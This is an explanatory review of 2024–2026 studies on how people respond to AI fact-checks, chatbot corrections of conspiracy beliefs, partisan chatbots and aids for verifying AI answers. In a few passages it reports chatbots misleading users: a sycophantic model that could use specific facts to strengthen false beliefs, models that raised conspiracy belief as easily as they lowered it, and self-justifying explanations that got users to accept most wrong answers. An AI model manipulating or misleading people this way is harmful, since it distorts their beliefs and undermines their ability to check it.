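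Confirming true claims matters because people can be too doubtful as well as too trusting. Wack and Warren cite an analysis of 67 experimental articles that found people were worse at recognising true news than false news. X's Community Notes can't help with this because its rules allow it to publicly show only notes that call a post misleading, but contributors still wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts in the sample.

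AI checks may also be replacing human ones. Indicator describes a study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used data from the three months before Grok arrived on X to predict Community Notes activity without it. Over the next three months, the numbers of contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes were all lower than predicted. Other causes that the forecast missed could explain the shortfall. If Grok did cause it, X's users gained quick answers but got fewer separate checks by people.

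### Chatbots configured to lean left or right

Political trust in a tool can depend on its name, its sources or what it says. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) varied the sources and statements of a chatbot built on GPT-5.1. The left-leaning version searched outlets such as The Guardian and Mother Jones, and the right-leaning one searched outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. The researchers instructed each version to express its side's principles, but also to cite one or two fact-checking sites if possible.

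The 705 participants, all American adults, each rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale. They then asked a chatbot about each headline and rated it again. In the first experiment, 412 people used each of the two chatbots for four headlines. In the second, 293 people chose one chatbot and used it for all eight. The table shows the average change in trust.

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
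|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

No group rated the headlines twice without help, so each person's first rating serves as the baseline. Some people may have changed their rating because they reconsidered or guessed what the researchers wanted. But that would not explain why trust in true headlines rose after one verdict and fell after the other.

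A wrong "false" verdict lowered trust in a true headline about as much as a correct "true" verdict raised it. People were somewhat better at resisting a wrong "true" verdict, which raised trust in false headlines by less than half as much as a correct one raised trust in true headlines, even though false headlines started with lower trust and had more room to rise. The chatbots were right about 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the version and the type of headline, so these errors were uncommon, but a less accurate chatbot could do considerable harm.

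The label "unverifiable" usually lowered trust, whereas ChatGPT 3.5's uncertain answers had raised belief in two false headlines. The wording may explain the difference. ChatGPT's uncertain answers often began by saying that the event was possible, which sounds like mild support, while "unverifiable" sounds like a warning. An abstention can therefore raise or lower belief, even though it is supposed to leave the question open.

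In the study by He and colleagues, the chatbot's politics mattered little. When a true headline was politically distant from the participant, trust rose less if the chatbot also seemed distant than if it seemed moderately distant. They found no such pattern for false headlines.

Given a choice, 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning chatbot and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Those conservatives got slightly less accurate answers about true headlines, because the right-leaning chatbot identified 80% to 86% of them correctly, compared with 88% to 91% for the left-leaning one. Both chatbots had access to professional fact-checks. A slanted chatbot without them might make more mistakes, and these results suggest its users would often believe it.

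### Whether people accept corrections against their side

People in these experiments generally accepted such corrections, although the cited source can make a difference. In *Citation Choices in AI-Generated Fact-Checking*, Zhu, Cheng and Chen (2026) showed 682 people in the United States fake news that suited or opposed their politics, then an AI verdict that cited a source from their own side, the other side or a third party. Citing a source from the participant's side made the correction more effective when the false story also favoured that side.

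This can reflect good reasoning as well as loyalty. Suppose a partisan outlet debunks 40% of the false stories that help its own side and wrongly "debunks" 2% of the true ones. It is then 20 times as likely to debunk a false story as a true one. An opposing outlet that debunks 90% of the same false stories and 30% of the true ones is only 3 times as likely. The first outlet's debunk is stronger evidence because its usual bias runs the other way. An AI tool could therefore help by looking for such a source, provided the source did its own reporting.

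Warning people that an AI is biased can make its corrections less persuasive, even if the evidence stays the same. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 people in the United States had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Those who first read a short message saying the model was biased against their party changed their minds less than those who first read a neutral message. Politicians could use such warnings to protect false claims, although the warnings are useful when the bias is real.

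AI fact-checks may affect behaviour differently from belief. The LSE USAPP blog (2025) describes a simulated social media feed in which 1,450 Republicans saw posts endorsing real statements by Donald Trump, most of them false. It suggests that AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce engagement with such posts. But people may avoid sharing a statement labelled false while still believing it.

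### Why conversations reduce conspiracy beliefs

Conspiracy theories are a harder test because believers often have reasons ready and distrust official sources. Costello, Pennycook and Rand had already found that conversations with AI can reduce such beliefs. In *Just the Facts* (2026), they removed parts of the conversation one at a time to learn which one caused the reduction.

The two experiments included 2,193 American adults who described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why. The AI summarised the belief in one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation in which the AI argued against the theory. Only people who started at 50 or above counted, and their average starting rating was about 81. The first experiment used GPT-4 and the second used GPT-5.2.

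| Version | Participants | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: standard conversation | 333 | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 127 | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 137 | 13.8 |
| People warned that the AI would try to persuade them | 132 | 9.1 |
| Presented as a debate | 131 | 11.9 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 |
| Second experiment: standard conversation | 336 | 14.6 |
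| A single message from the AI | 364 | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something unrelated | 203 | 1.4 |

Two other versions, which changed how the researchers measured belief, also gave results close to the standard one. The effect clearly weakened only when the researchers removed the evidence and reasoning. The AI then still said that the theory was false, but relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. A sympathetic verdict without evidence apparently persuaded people much less than reasons that addressed their own arguments.

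In the first experiment, the researchers could detect only large differences between versions, of about six or seven points, so they may have missed some effect of warmth or length. The "no facts" instruction also removed several things at once, including citations and precise claims, so the researchers can't tell which of them mattered most.

Costello and colleagues combined the second experiment with two earlier ones and found that the effect grew by about two points for each step on a seven-point scale of trust in AI. But people with fairly low trust still reduced their belief by 10.7 points more than those in comparison groups. In the second experiment, the effect didn't differ significantly between Republicans and Democrats.

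The size of the change suggests that people didn't simply defer to the AI. Someone who moved by the average amount in the second experiment, from 80.5% to 65.9% sure, would have divided their odds by about 2.1. A "false" verdict from a checker with the 90% and 10% rates used earlier would justify dividing them by 9, leaving that person 31% sure. Among people who began more than 50% sure, 23% ended below 50%, compared with 1.5% after an unrelated conversation. These effects are large for a short correction, but most people who began as believers still believed afterward.

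Factual arguments can also persuade people of something false, so being open to evidence protects people only if the chatbot selects the evidence fairly. He and colleagues cite a preliminary study in which language models were "as effective at increasing conspiracy belief as decreasing it". The AI in *Just the Facts* was instructed to argue against conspiracy theories, most of which were presumably false. A sycophantic chatbot could use equally specific facts to strengthen belief in them, as the model of false confidence in perfectly rational users showed.

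### Better answers without better judgement

A person who accepts a correction may still be unable to judge the next claim alone. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people from the United States and Britain over four weeks. In sessions at the start, after two weeks and after four weeks, participants judged whether four news items, each with a headline and an image, were real or fake. They discussed the items with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, judged them again, and then judged new items without help.

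The conversations raised accuracy on the discussed items by an average of 21 points. When people began with a wrong answer, they changed it in 81% of conversations, and when they began with a right answer, they kept it in 99%. This is the best case for the chatbot, because before the study the researchers had removed the six items it got wrong. The study therefore can't show whether participants could have resisted a wrong verdict.

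Unaided accuracy after the conversations was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. The decline came from fake items, while accuracy on real ones stayed about the same. Unaided accuracy before the conversations also fell between the first and last sessions, by 6.8 points, but that change was not statistically significant. The scores from before the conversations are a fairer measure of lasting skill, since tiredness or short-term reliance on the chatbot could lower scores immediately afterward.

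The study gives good reason to doubt that the conversations taught people to spot fakes, but weaker evidence that the conversations made them worse at it. No group did the same task for a month without AI, so the study can't rule out that participants became bored or that the later items were harder. Of the 105 people recruited, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded 10 more for failing attention checks.

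Participants' impressions of their learning were unreliable. The researchers classed 18 of the 67 participants as growing more confident that the AI was teaching them, but accuracy across all 67 did not improve. After four weeks, one participant said that the chatbot had checked the stories for them and that they had been "fairly passive".

The style of the conversation may matter. When the AI asked guiding questions, people tended to do worse during the conversation but better on fake items afterwards. When it asked how confident they were, they tended to do worse afterwards. Rani and colleagues tested many such styles, so some of these links could be due to chance. But the result for guiding questions fits the common experience that people learn more from working something out than from hearing the answer.

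### Documents, passages and AI explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, compared three aids for checking AI answers. They asked 162 people in the United States to check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The questions included where a study took place and what it found. The researchers had added plausible errors, so on average 30% of the answers were wrong.

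One group of 54 could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the third saw an AI explanation. The first four rows below come from the study, and the last two follow from them. If h is the share of correct answers that people accepted and f the share of wrong answers they accepted, then:

- all answers accepted = 0.7h + 0.3f
- accuracy = 0.7h + 0.3(1 − f)

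| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Correct answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The differences in overall accuracy were small and not statistically significant, but people who read AI explanations accepted about 60% of the wrong answers, compared with 19% for those who read passages. They were 1.6 times as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one. The ratio was 3.5 for people who read the full article and 4.4 for those who read passages.

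If only 10% of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, the explanation group would have had the highest accuracy, at 92%, because it accepted almost everything. Someone using a very reliable tool could therefore find its explanations quick and satisfactory but miss most of the errors that a check is supposed to catch.

The researchers told participants that "a different AI" would check each answer, but the same model, GPT-OSS 20B, wrote both the answers and the explanations. They also instructed it to justify each answer, although it sometimes wrote objections to wrong ones anyway. A prompt that asked for arguments on both sides might have worked better. But the set-up resembles a user asking a chatbot to explain its own verdict, and participants didn't seem to notice that the explanations weren't independent of the answers. They trusted the explanations about as much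 as the other groups trusted the article's own text.

Passages worked well for simple facts, such as a location. For lists and summaries, people were significantly more accurate with the full article than with AI explanations, and accuracy with passages fell in between. A passage of a few paragraphs may omit something that a summary needs.

### How often people open the sources

Irons and colleagues excluded articles on which participants had barely used the aids, so their results describe people who looked at the material, which many users of ordinary chatbots don't do. The earlier experiments with chat search and Copilot suggest that people seldom open links, but neither gives a reliable rate of link opening for the chatbots and search summaries people use in late 2026.

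In the 2024 headline experiment, the opt-in group opened just over half of the available checks, which appeared directly below the headline and took one click. People probably open cited sources much less often, because doing so usually means leaving the answer, waiting for another site to load and finding the relevant passage.

Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave a verdict with no supporting evidence. Readers of the answers without a named source or link could still search for one, but they wouldn't know which source Grok had used, or whether it had used any.
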